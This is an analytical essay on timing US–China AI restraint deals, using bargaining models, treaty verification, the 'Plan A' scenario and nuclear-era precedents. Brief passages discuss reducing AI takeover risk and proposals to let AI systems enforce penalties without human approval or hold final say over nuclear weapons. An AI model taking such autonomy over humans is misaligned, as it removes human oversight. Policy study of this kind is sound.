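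In the essay's example, the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both sides care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each side would accept as little as 100 guaranteed units instead of racing, but a deal could give each of them 5,000. If the leader's chance of winning is p, the leader would need at least 10^(4p) units to accept a deal, and the laggard would need at least 10^(4(1 − p)). The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting these two amounts.

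| Leader's chance of winning | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both sides prefer an equal split to a race as long as the leader's chance is below about 92%.

Waiting for news reduces the average gain from a deal. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80% today, and news over the next six months will move it to 95% or 65% with equal probability. The gain is 8,409 units today. In six months it will be 3,689 if the chance rises to 95% or 9,577 if it falls to 65%, an average of 6,633. Forethought proves that waiting lowers the average gain from any starting odds, because a move towards certainty lowers the gain by more than an equal move the other way can raise it.

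The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the gain equally, the leader gets 5,789 units by settling today. Waiting would bring it either 8,154 or 5,187, and it values that gamble at about 6,500. The laggard gets 4,211 today and values waiting at only about 2,980. Their values for waiting add up to less than the 10,000 units they would share today, so the laggard can secure an early deal that leaves both better off than waiting, for example by offering the leader 6,600 units now.

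In this argument the leader is the side with a reason to hold out, but in the earlier example it was the side in a hurry. Forethought assumes that both sides have already allowed for every predictable change, so only surprises move the odds. In the earlier example, the leader's chance of winning fell on a schedule that both could see. A leader that expects a steady decline therefore has more reason to hurry than one that expects a surprise to settle the race.

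The insurance argument applies only to deals that divide what the winner would control. A pause that doesn't settle the shares postpones the gamble without insuring anyone. The gain in the example also comes entirely from risk aversion. If each side valued every additional unit of resources equally, the expected values of their chances in the race would already add up to the total, and insurance would add nothing. A deal would then be worthwhile only if it avoided the danger of the race, which the example leaves out.

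### The case against settling early

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to, so the essay considers deals with limited terms. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove, and they provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty feasible.

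If a restraint deal has an expiry date, the side that is stronger at renewal can demand better terms, and both sides may race to strengthen their positions as the date approaches. A leader with a shrinking lead should expect to lose from this, since the laggard will probably be stronger by then.

An early deal would also be hard to enforce. Once one side is confident that it could take almost everything by breaking the deal, damage to its reputation no longer deters it, and the methods for monitoring the deal would be largely untested. Even so, Forethought considers resource-sharing deals between great powers the most promising kind of early deal, though also the hardest to achieve.

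Some critics think the laggard's enthusiasm for an early deal is a warning. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, claims that China wants international AI arms control because it is behind and because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. It compares this to Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. The claim about China's intentions is hard to test from outside, but a country that is behind has good reason to want a deal whether or not it plans to cheat. The critics' argument is a better reason for strict checks than for delaying the offer.

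### What a leader might wait for

A leader could wait until governments take the danger more seriously. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that many states that signed nuclear treaties believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that this belief led states to accept international inspections they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise expects more countries to join once they understand the risks. But it warns that superintelligence may arrive soon, and that some developments in AI would make reliable verification impossible. Governments might become convinced only after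 one of these things has happened.

A leader could also wait for better ways to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes many verification methods as early-stage ideas that appear feasible. Some of them need a long sequence of steps that extra money cannot speed up, so work on them has to start well before a deal begins.

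Others think the leader need not wait for new tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead. This would replace a technical obstacle with a political one, because each government would have to open its most valuable companies to scrutiny. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. For example, better analysis tools help inspectors detect cheating but also help them infer secrets the deal does not cover.

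Delay alone does not make an agreement cheaper to verify. According to Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, research and policy work done now can reduce both the later cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall, which would let more actors break an agreement and make enforcement harder. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, which would keep a later deal possible without committing the US to one.

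### When the gap itself blocks a deal

*The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines a deal in which the laggard gives up its pursuit of the most powerful AI and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

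In the model, each side can fund research in every period. Research produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both sides. Each discovery brings a lasting benefit, which is larger if the rival lacks that discovery. One discovery will be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and hurts the loser. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the rival an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, both go back to competing permanently.

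A close laggard has a real chance of winning, so it is reluctant to stop. A distant laggard gives up little by stopping, but the leader then has less reason to pay it. In one worked case, only a gap of two discoveries allows a deal. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find that it occurs when:

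- discoveries come quickly enough;
- the benefit of an ordinary discovery is in a middle range;
- any single discovery is unlikely to be the transformative one;
- the difference between winning and losing the race is large.

High stakes make a deal possible because they give a leader that might be overtaken more reason to fear losing. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same case, no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard would always accept one, but the leader never wants to share.

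A deal is sometimes possible even when the gap is wide. If accidents would do enough harm, even a leader that is far ahead will share discoveries to stop the laggard from causing them. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out of the race on its own. If they are valuable enough, the two will race however wide the gap is.

The Goldilocks effect means that the opportunity for a deal can open as the leader's lead shrinks and then close again. This complicates the common advice to widen the lead first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises the IFP report, lists extending the American lead as a way to gain leverage in negotiations. In the Goldilocks case, a leader that widened its lead too far would lose interest in using that leverage.

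The American lead may be closer to the other end of the range. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September 2026 summit that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. But the model measures the gap in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries a six-month lead represents.

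The model also shows why a leader cannot always offer money instead of sharing discoveries. If the leader pays the laggard to stop and continues its own research, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and plans to resume racing before then. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the laggard remains able to threaten a race. Money can still work when discoveries are rare, because the payments are then likely to last a long time.

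Stafford and Trager also find that a deal does not always need good monitoring. In one version of their model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard does secret research. A deal can still hold if transformative AI is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because the laggard then expects to lose more from secret research than it gains. This weakens the argument for waiting until verification is ready, but only for deals in which the leader alone continues its research. Such deals do nothing about the danger of the leader's own work.

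### The game behind a joint pause

In a joint pause, the leader makes no new discoveries to share, so the deal needs another incentive. In Gan's game, that incentive is the threat to restart. As in the earlier table, each side gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both advance. If one side breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

These figures use the values given earlier for survival (1), full control (4) and development (−0.8), and assume a value of −0.2 for pausing. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither side advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A side that breaks out successfully gains full control, so its payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The side that waited gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

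The game has four steps.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a breakout. If the laggard refuses, both sides race and get 1.0.
2. If the laggard accepts, each side pays 27m for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each side then either pauses or secretly advances.
4. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other side can restart, and both get 1.0. If they do not, the breakout succeeds.

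The response window is the time before a breakout becomes decisive. For a laggard that cheats, Gan sets this window equal to the catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. The threat to restart is credible because restarting has a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for continuing to wait.

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter a breakout. If inspectors discover a breakout in time with probability q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average and complying yields 2.5, so complying is at least as good when q is 32% or more. If inspectors discover breakouts at a rate of m a month, the probability of discovery over a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so mw has to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 a month.

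Each side gains 1.5 from holding back together and loses 27m to monitoring, so it will accept monitoring only up to m = 0.056. The critical window is the one at which this maximum equals the minimum needed for deterrence. It is 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months using the unrounded value of m. If the laggard could catch up in less time than that, each side would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter it than it would gain from the deal.

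A deal at this limit would make many governments nervous. At the cheapest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a breakout would succeed about two times out of three. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either side would pay for gives only a 49% chance of discovering a breakout in time. The deal relies on governments weighing average payoffs, so a government willing to gamble might cheat anyway. Gan also notes that both sides might still race even under adequate monitoring, because each will race if it expects the other to.

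### How long the pause can last

As growing stocks of chips cut the laggard's catch-up time during the pause, monitoring has to improve, and its cost rises.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Cost of monitoring, each side | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
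| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the deal stops being worthwhile at month 18.9 by Gan's estimate, which is well short of Plan A's five years.

The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when the 36-month pause that Gan assumes has less time left than a cheating laggard would need. At double the price, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the window at the start, so cooperation never begins.

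Slow reactions also shorten the pause. The last date is month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery, and month 10.9 if it needs two. Faster growth in chips has a similar effect. The last date is also month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

The two sides can gain time by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and checking that both do it. In Gan's illustration, this reduces the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. This makes the deal more valuable and a breakout less tempting, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

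All these months count from the day the pause begins, so month 18.9 is not a deadline for making the offer. They are also not forecasts, since Gan states that his values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and he chose the price of monitoring for illustration. He also treats a laggard overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win. But in his scenario the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule, so a breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The results are more useful for showing what lengthens or shortens a pause than for setting a date.

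### Why near equals do worse

The date of the offer affects what kind of laggard the leader faces when the pause begins. Gan compares laggards that are all six months behind the leader. Those that copy less leave the leader less time to respond, so the pause ends sooner.

| Share of progress copied | Window at the start (months) | Gain from the deal after monitoring | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|
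| 81% | 12.0 | 0.64 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 0.36 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 0.14 | Month 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 | None | Never |

A leader that waits while its rival builds up its own research therefore moves down this table, even if its lead in months stays the same. To start a deal with a laggard that copies nothing, the leader would need a lead of at least 11.6 months if the laggard had equal computing power, 7.3 months if it had half as much, and 4.9 months if it had a quarter. Cheaper monitoring makes the most difference. At half the price, a deal could start even with a laggard that had equal computing power and was only six months behind.

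If the two sides are level, a breakout puts the cheater ahead at once, and the deal depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no deal can start, but if it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

A leader can also shorten the pause by asking for too much. Gan assumes that a deal gives each side the share of control it would expect from a race. If the leader's share is 55% instead of 50%, the laggard gains less from the deal, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it moves to month 2.9. If a leader that would expect 55% from a race offers an equal split instead, Gan's formulas shorten the critical window from 8.9 months to 7.0, and the last date returns to about month 18. The concession lowers the leader's gain of 1.56 by 0.18.

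### When the race is very dangerous

Gan's payoffs reflect how governments might see the danger, but the scenario behind his model is much more dangerous. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% if both sides keep to a 36-month pause. With a risk that high, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the laggard.

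Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive. After 6.1 months, the threat to race becomes credible and can sustain cooperation until month 10.4. The game does not explain what would hold the pause together for the first six months. The two sides might do some of the research before the pause begins, though Gan does not model this.

Too little danger also weakens a deal. When Gan lowers the probability that one developer racing at full speed causes a catastrophe from 75% to 25%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the deal is worth so much less that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 5.3. Waiting for governments to take the danger seriously can therefore help a deal start, but only as long as they would still restart after a breakout.

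### A rule for picking the date

A leader whose advantage is shrinking on a predictable schedule should plan to make its offer now, and delay only if one of the following checks shows a reason to wait. The checks are in order, because passing a later one cannot make up for failing an earlier one.

1. **Would the leader restart after discovering a breakout?** If a race looks too dangerous to rejoin, monitoring deters nobody. The leader should propose joint safety research now and a later start for the pause.
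2. **Is the laggard's catch-up time longer than the critical window plus the time needed to restart?** If so, a pause can start with the checks available today. If not, the start has to wait until monitoring gets cheaper, the leader can react faster or the lead grows.
3. **Is monitoring getting cheaper faster than the catch-up time is falling?** In Gan's game, the cost of deterring a breakout is proportional to the price of monitoring divided by the response window. If the laggard's copied share fell from 81% to 61%, the window would shrink by 24%, so the price of monitoring would have to fall by at least 24% to make up for it. The saving also has to cover the leverage that the leader loses by waiting. In the earlier example, where a race destroyed 20% of the value, a six-month delay cost the leader 18.2 of its 74 points.
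4. **Does either side think the race is nearly won?** A leader that is almost certain of winning gains little from a deal and may have no reason to offer one until the gap narrows. If the laggard is too confident, the leader can keep its offer open past the model release or other event that the laggard is counting on.

If only the second check fails and cheaper monitoring is on the way, the leader can still make its offer now and have the pause start when that monitoring is ready. This preserves its leverage only if the laggard cannot renegotiate the terms before then.

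The catch-up time is the figure most likely to change the date of the offer. A six-month lead easily passes the second check if the rival needs 12 months to catch up, but barely passes if the rival needs 7.6 months. A leader should find out how much of its rival's progress is copied before delaying an offer to wait for better inspection tools.

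## Writing terms that hold after the lead is gone

A leader that signs early will still be under the deal after its lead is gone. Because of the commitment problem, the terms must make each side prefer staying in the deal to leaving it at every later date. Gan cites Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries a reason to join and comply, and he applies the same test to an AI pause.

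The earlier example of the commitment problem can show which terms pass. As before, control is worth 1 point per period, or 10 points in total after discounting later periods, and a race takes 1 point from each side. This time, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.8 today to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.5, where it stays. Racing on those four dates is worth 7, 6, 5 and 4 points to the leader and 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the laggard. Under a deal, the two sides share each period's point, for example by dividing the permitted computing power.

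### Fixed shares or a schedule

Fixed shares can survive a small shift in power. If the leader's chance of winning a race stops falling at 0.7 and the leader gets three quarters of every point, neither side ever does better by racing. In the earlier version, the laggard could still demand more after the shift, because refusing the demand led straight to a race. If the old shares instead stay in force until one side walks out, the leader has little reason to accept the demand, because the laggard would get 2 points by walking out and 2.5 by staying.

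Fixed shares fail if the leader's chance of winning drops far enough. Once that chance is 0.5, the laggard will leave the deal unless it gets at least 0.4 of each point. If the leader granted 0.4 from the start, it would get only 6 points in total, and it can get 7 by racing today. Shares that change on a schedule can satisfy both sides. If the leader keeps everything for three periods and 0.6 of each point after that, the deal is worth 7.08 points to it today, and neither side ever gains by racing.

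The schedule keeps the laggard from leaving the deal, but it may give the leader a reason to leave. If the laggard catches up more slowly than the drafters expected, and the leader's chance of winning is still 0.8 when the laggard's share is due to rise, the leader can get 7 points by racing and only 6 by staying. Instead of using dates, the drafters could link the shares to a measure of the gap, such as audited chip counts or scores on agreed tests. The laggard would then have a reason to buy more chips or tune its models to the tests.

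### Review dates and expiry dates

If the two sides cannot agree on new terms, the old ones continue after a review date but end at an expiry date. That difference can decide whether a leader signs. Suppose the date falls at the start of the fourth period, when the two sides have just drawn level. The table shows the most the leader can get from a deal signed today if the laggard concedes everything until then.

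| What happens in the fourth period | Most the leader can get |
|---|---|
| The old terms continue, with 0.6 for the leader | 7.08 |
| The terms end, and the sides agree on an equal split | 6.36 |
| The terms end, and the sides race | 5.63 |

Racing today is worth 7 to this leader, so it would sign only if the old terms continue. The laggard should prefer an expiry date, because its bargaining power will peak when the terms end.

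An expiry date helps because governments that fear getting stuck with bad terms may refuse to sign anything permanent, and a deal with no way out may collapse at the first serious dispute. But the build-up before an expiry date may end in no deal at all, as happened when the naval treaties between the world wars lapsed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* lists more recent examples. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and wrote parts of Plan A, concludes that the parties should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

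A drafter can fix the division of gains and leave the technical rules open to revision. Gan cites Baker (2023), who draws on nuclear verification and stresses the need to update an AI treaty's rules as the technology changes. Inspectors could revise the list of forbidden training methods every year without changing each side's share of the gains. The laggard might still use these reviews to renegotiate the shares, for example by refusing a new rule until it got more chips.

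### One large concession or many small ones

A leader can make concessions in return for restraint, either all at once or in instalments. Schwarz and Sonin (2008), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, study a strong party that extracts concessions from a weaker one by threatening war, when neither can make binding commitments. They find that a continuous stream of concessions keeps the peace better than a single large one. Such a stream can support a lasting agreement between risk-neutral parties even when the concessions shift the balance of power, but it may fail if the parties are risk-averse.

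The example shows why instalments work better than a single transfer. Suppose the leader's chance stops falling at 0.7, so that racing will be worth 2 points to the laggard from the next period on. If the leader hands over 2.5 points' worth of technology today and nothing later, the laggard can keep the technology and race anyway. If the leader instead hands over 0.25 points' worth in every period, the laggard would always lose 2.5 points of future transfers by racing, which is more than the 2 points that racing is worth.

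Providing concessions in instalments prevents a laggard from taking them all at once and leaving the deal, but the leader may stop providing them once the laggard is no longer a threat. Some concessions also cannot come in instalments. A leader can withhold next month's computing power, but it cannot take back an algorithm that the laggard already understands.

Schwarz and Sonin also find that a party can extract payments by taking steps that merely raise the chance of war, even if war would hurt it too. In a restraint deal, a laggard could delay inspections or test the limits of a rule to get better terms. If the only penalty is a return to racing, the leader will probably tolerate each small violation. The drafters could let the leader withhold one instalment for each breach without ending the deal.

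### Limits on the laggard's growth

A cap on both sides' chips would stop the laggard's catch-up time from falling during a pause, and matched safety research could prolong the pause further. But a cap that froze the present balance would be unattractive to a laggard with a tenth of the leader's chips.

A cap on visible chips also makes hidden ones more important. Suppose a country has hidden 1% of the world's chips. Those chips would fall to about 0.01% of the total if the visible stock grew a hundredfold, but would stay at 1% if the visible stock were capped at its current size. A drafter who worries most about secret projects would therefore let the visible stock grow, while one who worries most about a breakout from the declared data centres would cap it.

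### What Plan A asks of each side

The most detailed proposal for a deal under shifting power is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States proposes the deal while it still has a clear lead, and China accepts.

According to a summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, the two countries first pause all new training, negotiate during the pause, and resume training only under the new rules. A laggard then has much less to gain from prolonging the talks, because it cannot train better models while they last, though it can still accumulate chips.

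Astral Codex Ten describes the main terms:

- **Chips.** The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through customer records and move them to the audited data centres.
- **Pace.** Until the planned pause, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate and at the same time.
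- **Sharing.** Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models, which become available to everyone in the world.

Companies must also publish their research methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this rule because outsiders could then learn which methods are dangerous and stop their use.

The last major term, explained in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, makes each side's computers vulnerable to the other. The United States puts almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips run only while they receive encrypted messages from China. China's data centres are in Canada and need messages from the United States. If one side breaks the deal, the other can stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres. The project calls this mutually assured compute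 destruction.

### Spending the lead on purpose

Under Plan A, the leader gives up its lead in algorithms first, because publication lets Chinese companies use American methods at once. Its lead in computing power shrinks over about a decade. Forethought reports that the American share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. The American share of the two countries' combined computing power falls from 91% to 64%.

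These terms could remove the laggard's reason to wait. In the example, a laggard that waits until it has drawn level can expect an equal split worth 5 points in the fourth period, or about 3.6 today. If a deal gives it at least that much now, it gains nothing by waiting, even if it doubts that the leader would race. Giving the laggard 3.6 points leaves the leader with about 6.4. Racing today is worth 7 to the leader if a race is safe, but the leader does better to make the concession if a race carries more than about an 8% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing.

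Washington may not see it this way. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing would be attracted by access to algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and a position near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. In the example, some split satisfies both sides once the leader believes that racing is dangerous enough. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest against a government that considers the risk small, which would have little interest in a restraint deal anyway.

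Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed, China would have a better chance of winning the race that followed, because it would have the latest algorithms and far more chips than before. If the United States destroyed the Chinese data centres, China would lose most of the chips but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought still judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

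China may also see no need for the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. It doubts that a confident, rising country would accept such an invasive agreement over a gap of a few months. One of the scenario's authors conceded in reply that this would significantly weaken the case for China signing. But he added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally does.

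Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, now thinks the United States should instead start by regulating its own companies and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Much of China's progress depends on America's, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Going first would let China see that American restraint is real before committing itself. But the United States would give up part of its lead before getting anything in return, and China could decline the invitation and keep catching up.

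### Signing while keeping a covert project

A laggard could accept the terms and hide some of its chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A more detailed estimate, in the comments on a project member's post, *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. Before allowing for later detection, the middle estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of the 200 million or so that the scenario assumes exist at the start of 2029.

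The scenario puts a covert project's chance of success below 10% and concludes that China would not find one worthwhile. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing and cheating even if the project failed.

The example supports part of that objection. Suppose an equal split is worth 5 points to the laggard, and a covert project gives it a 10% chance of taking all 10. If discovery only restarts the race, which is worth 4 points to the laggard, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. If discovery leaves it with 1 point, a 12.5% chance is enough to deter it. Low odds of success are therefore not enough to deter cheating, which depends mostly on the penalty and on how likely inspectors are to find the project.

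Open research helps a covert project, because anyone can use the published methods. Plan A therefore relies mainly on more computing power to improve AI and holds back progress in algorithms. One author explained that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not. One commenter on the scenario wanted to go further and forbid researchers from publishing advances. Others replied that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe, and that if only the two governments saw the dangerous methods, each could use them without the other knowing.

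The date of the deal also matters. The scenario starts Plan A a year before AI can automate coding. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that covert projects become much more worrying if a deal starts after that point, because a hidden group could then do much more with the same number of chips.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors have to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes less secure. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even though both would gain from a limit.

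Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so his model leaves out this security loss. In his baseline, each side gains 0.64, net of monitoring, from a deal on the first day of the pause, so a country that expects to lose more than that by exposing its secrets would refuse to sign. After a year the gain is only 0.30, so the deal becomes more fragile just as the inspections become more intrusive.

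Plan A reduces the risk that inspectors will steal research secrets, since they cannot steal a method that its owner has already published. But each side would know the location of every data centre and could audit the machines that run the other's military and commercial work. In Coe and Vaynman's account, states refuse inspections because a rival could use the information to attack. Plan A depends on each side being able to attack the other's computers, so both governments would have to accept this danger.

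The monitoring would also expose private citizens. The critical review objects that optical taps would let governments read almost everything people ask an AI, and that a guarantee that companies keep no records would cover only a small part of the world's computing power. The author who replied said Plan A would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger part. He also argued that other plans would give governments even more power to spy, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it.

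### Whether the penalty would work

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Under Plan A, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal holds back better algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes a runaway increase in AI capability about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, that increase would therefore be about 25 times as fast as without the deal. If it failed in 2040, the increase would be about 600 times as fast, so one that might have taken a year could take a day.

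How fast the stock of computing power grows also affects how long a pause can last. In Gan's baseline, where computing power doubles every six months, the deal stops being worthwhile once the stock has grown about ninefold. According to Forethought, Plan A's stock grows by roughly 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. At the middle of that range, ninefold growth takes nearly five years, about as long as the planned pause. This comparison is rough and probably too favorable to Plan A, because Gan's laggard starts six months behind, whereas Plan A would bring China close to level before the pause begins.

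The deal therefore depends heavily on the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Forethought doubts that governments would detect a violation and act on it within days, or that they would choose to destroy the data centres at all. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, both would lose most of their computers, factories and robots, and with them most of their economies.

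China would also end up further behind. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in the same proportions as before the deal. In 2040, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States if it did nothing, and about a tenth as much if each destroyed the other's data centres. The United States would likewise gain ground if China cheated and the United States carried out its threat. The leader's threat is therefore easier to believe than the laggard's, and the laggard may fear that the leader will look for an excuse to carry it out.

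The critical review raises the opposite concern, that China might trigger the destruction if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's does. It also notes that radar can detect a missile launch, while a dangerous step in AI might be recognized only after a panel of experts had argued over it and agreed that it had happened.

The penalty gets even harder to use when more countries reach the frontier. Plan A calls for several companies in several countries to have advanced AI, so that no single company or government dominates. But Forethought points out that if Europe caught up and had data centres that only China could reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

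Forethought suggests two changes. AI systems could carry out the penalty without human approval, which would make it more believable but could make a false alarm disastrous. Alternatively, the deal could start by limiting chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Countries could add chips later if that proved safe, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, better algorithms can leak to covert projects, and AI systems that improve through new algorithms may be harder to oversee than ones that run on more chips. Forethought leans towards starting this way but is not sure it is safer. The AI Futures Project agrees that limiting chips would be easier to enforce, and wants someone to write that version out in detail.

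### Who decides when to restart

A pause can end on a set date or when the two sides agree that it is safe to continue. A date stops one side from prolonging the pause for its own advantage, but development may restart before anyone knows how to control the next systems. A safety condition avoids that risk, but a side that gains from delay can keep disputing whether the condition has been met. Plan A leans towards a condition. The scenario restarts development in 2040, but Astral Codex Ten would wait until 2100 if it took that long to be sure it was safe.

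The critical review argues that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. In one scene, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns continuously while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, Plan A bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The review argues that governments are unlikely to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve disagreements, and that any procedure acceptable to one of the two countries would probably be unacceptable to the other.

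The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose. He thought openness and the threat of destruction together would be better than the present situation, even if countries handled each dispute as it came, and he offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one that worked. Until then, the outcome of each dispute will depend on the balance of power at the time, which is what a leader with a shrinking lead has most reason to avoid. Such a leader should at least settle beforehand whether the pause continues or ends when the two sides disagree.

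Around 2040, Plan A would have the two countries give their AI systems the final say over a few powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons, once both are confident that those systems share human aims. The governments would keep control of everyday policy, but neither could break the deal by force, however strong it had become. According to Astral Codex Ten, each country may give its AI systems its own values and leave them to bargain over any conflicts. The commitment problem would then return unless those systems could make binding promises to each other.

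## How nuclear and naval leaders timed their offers

American governments also had to decide when to offer rivals a deal several times in the twentieth century, over battleships, atomic bombs, missiles and missile defences. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare what each side offered with what it privately thought.

| Subject and date | American position | Rival's answer | What followed |
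|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921–22 | Largest building programme | Accepted in three months | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Monopoly | Refused | Soviet test in 1949 |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Far ahead in numbers | Refused | Near parity by 1969 |
| Multiple-warhead missiles, 1969–72 | About four years ahead | No serious offer to answer | Soviet deployment from 1974 |
| Missile defence, 1972 | No clear lead | Accepted | Treaty lasted until 2002 |
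| North Korean reactors, 1994 | Rival close to a bomb | Accepted | Deal held for almost a decade |

### An early offer under a monopoly

In September 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to learn to make them. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he urged the president to approach Moscow without waiting. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three agreed never to use one without the consent of the other two. The three could then share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

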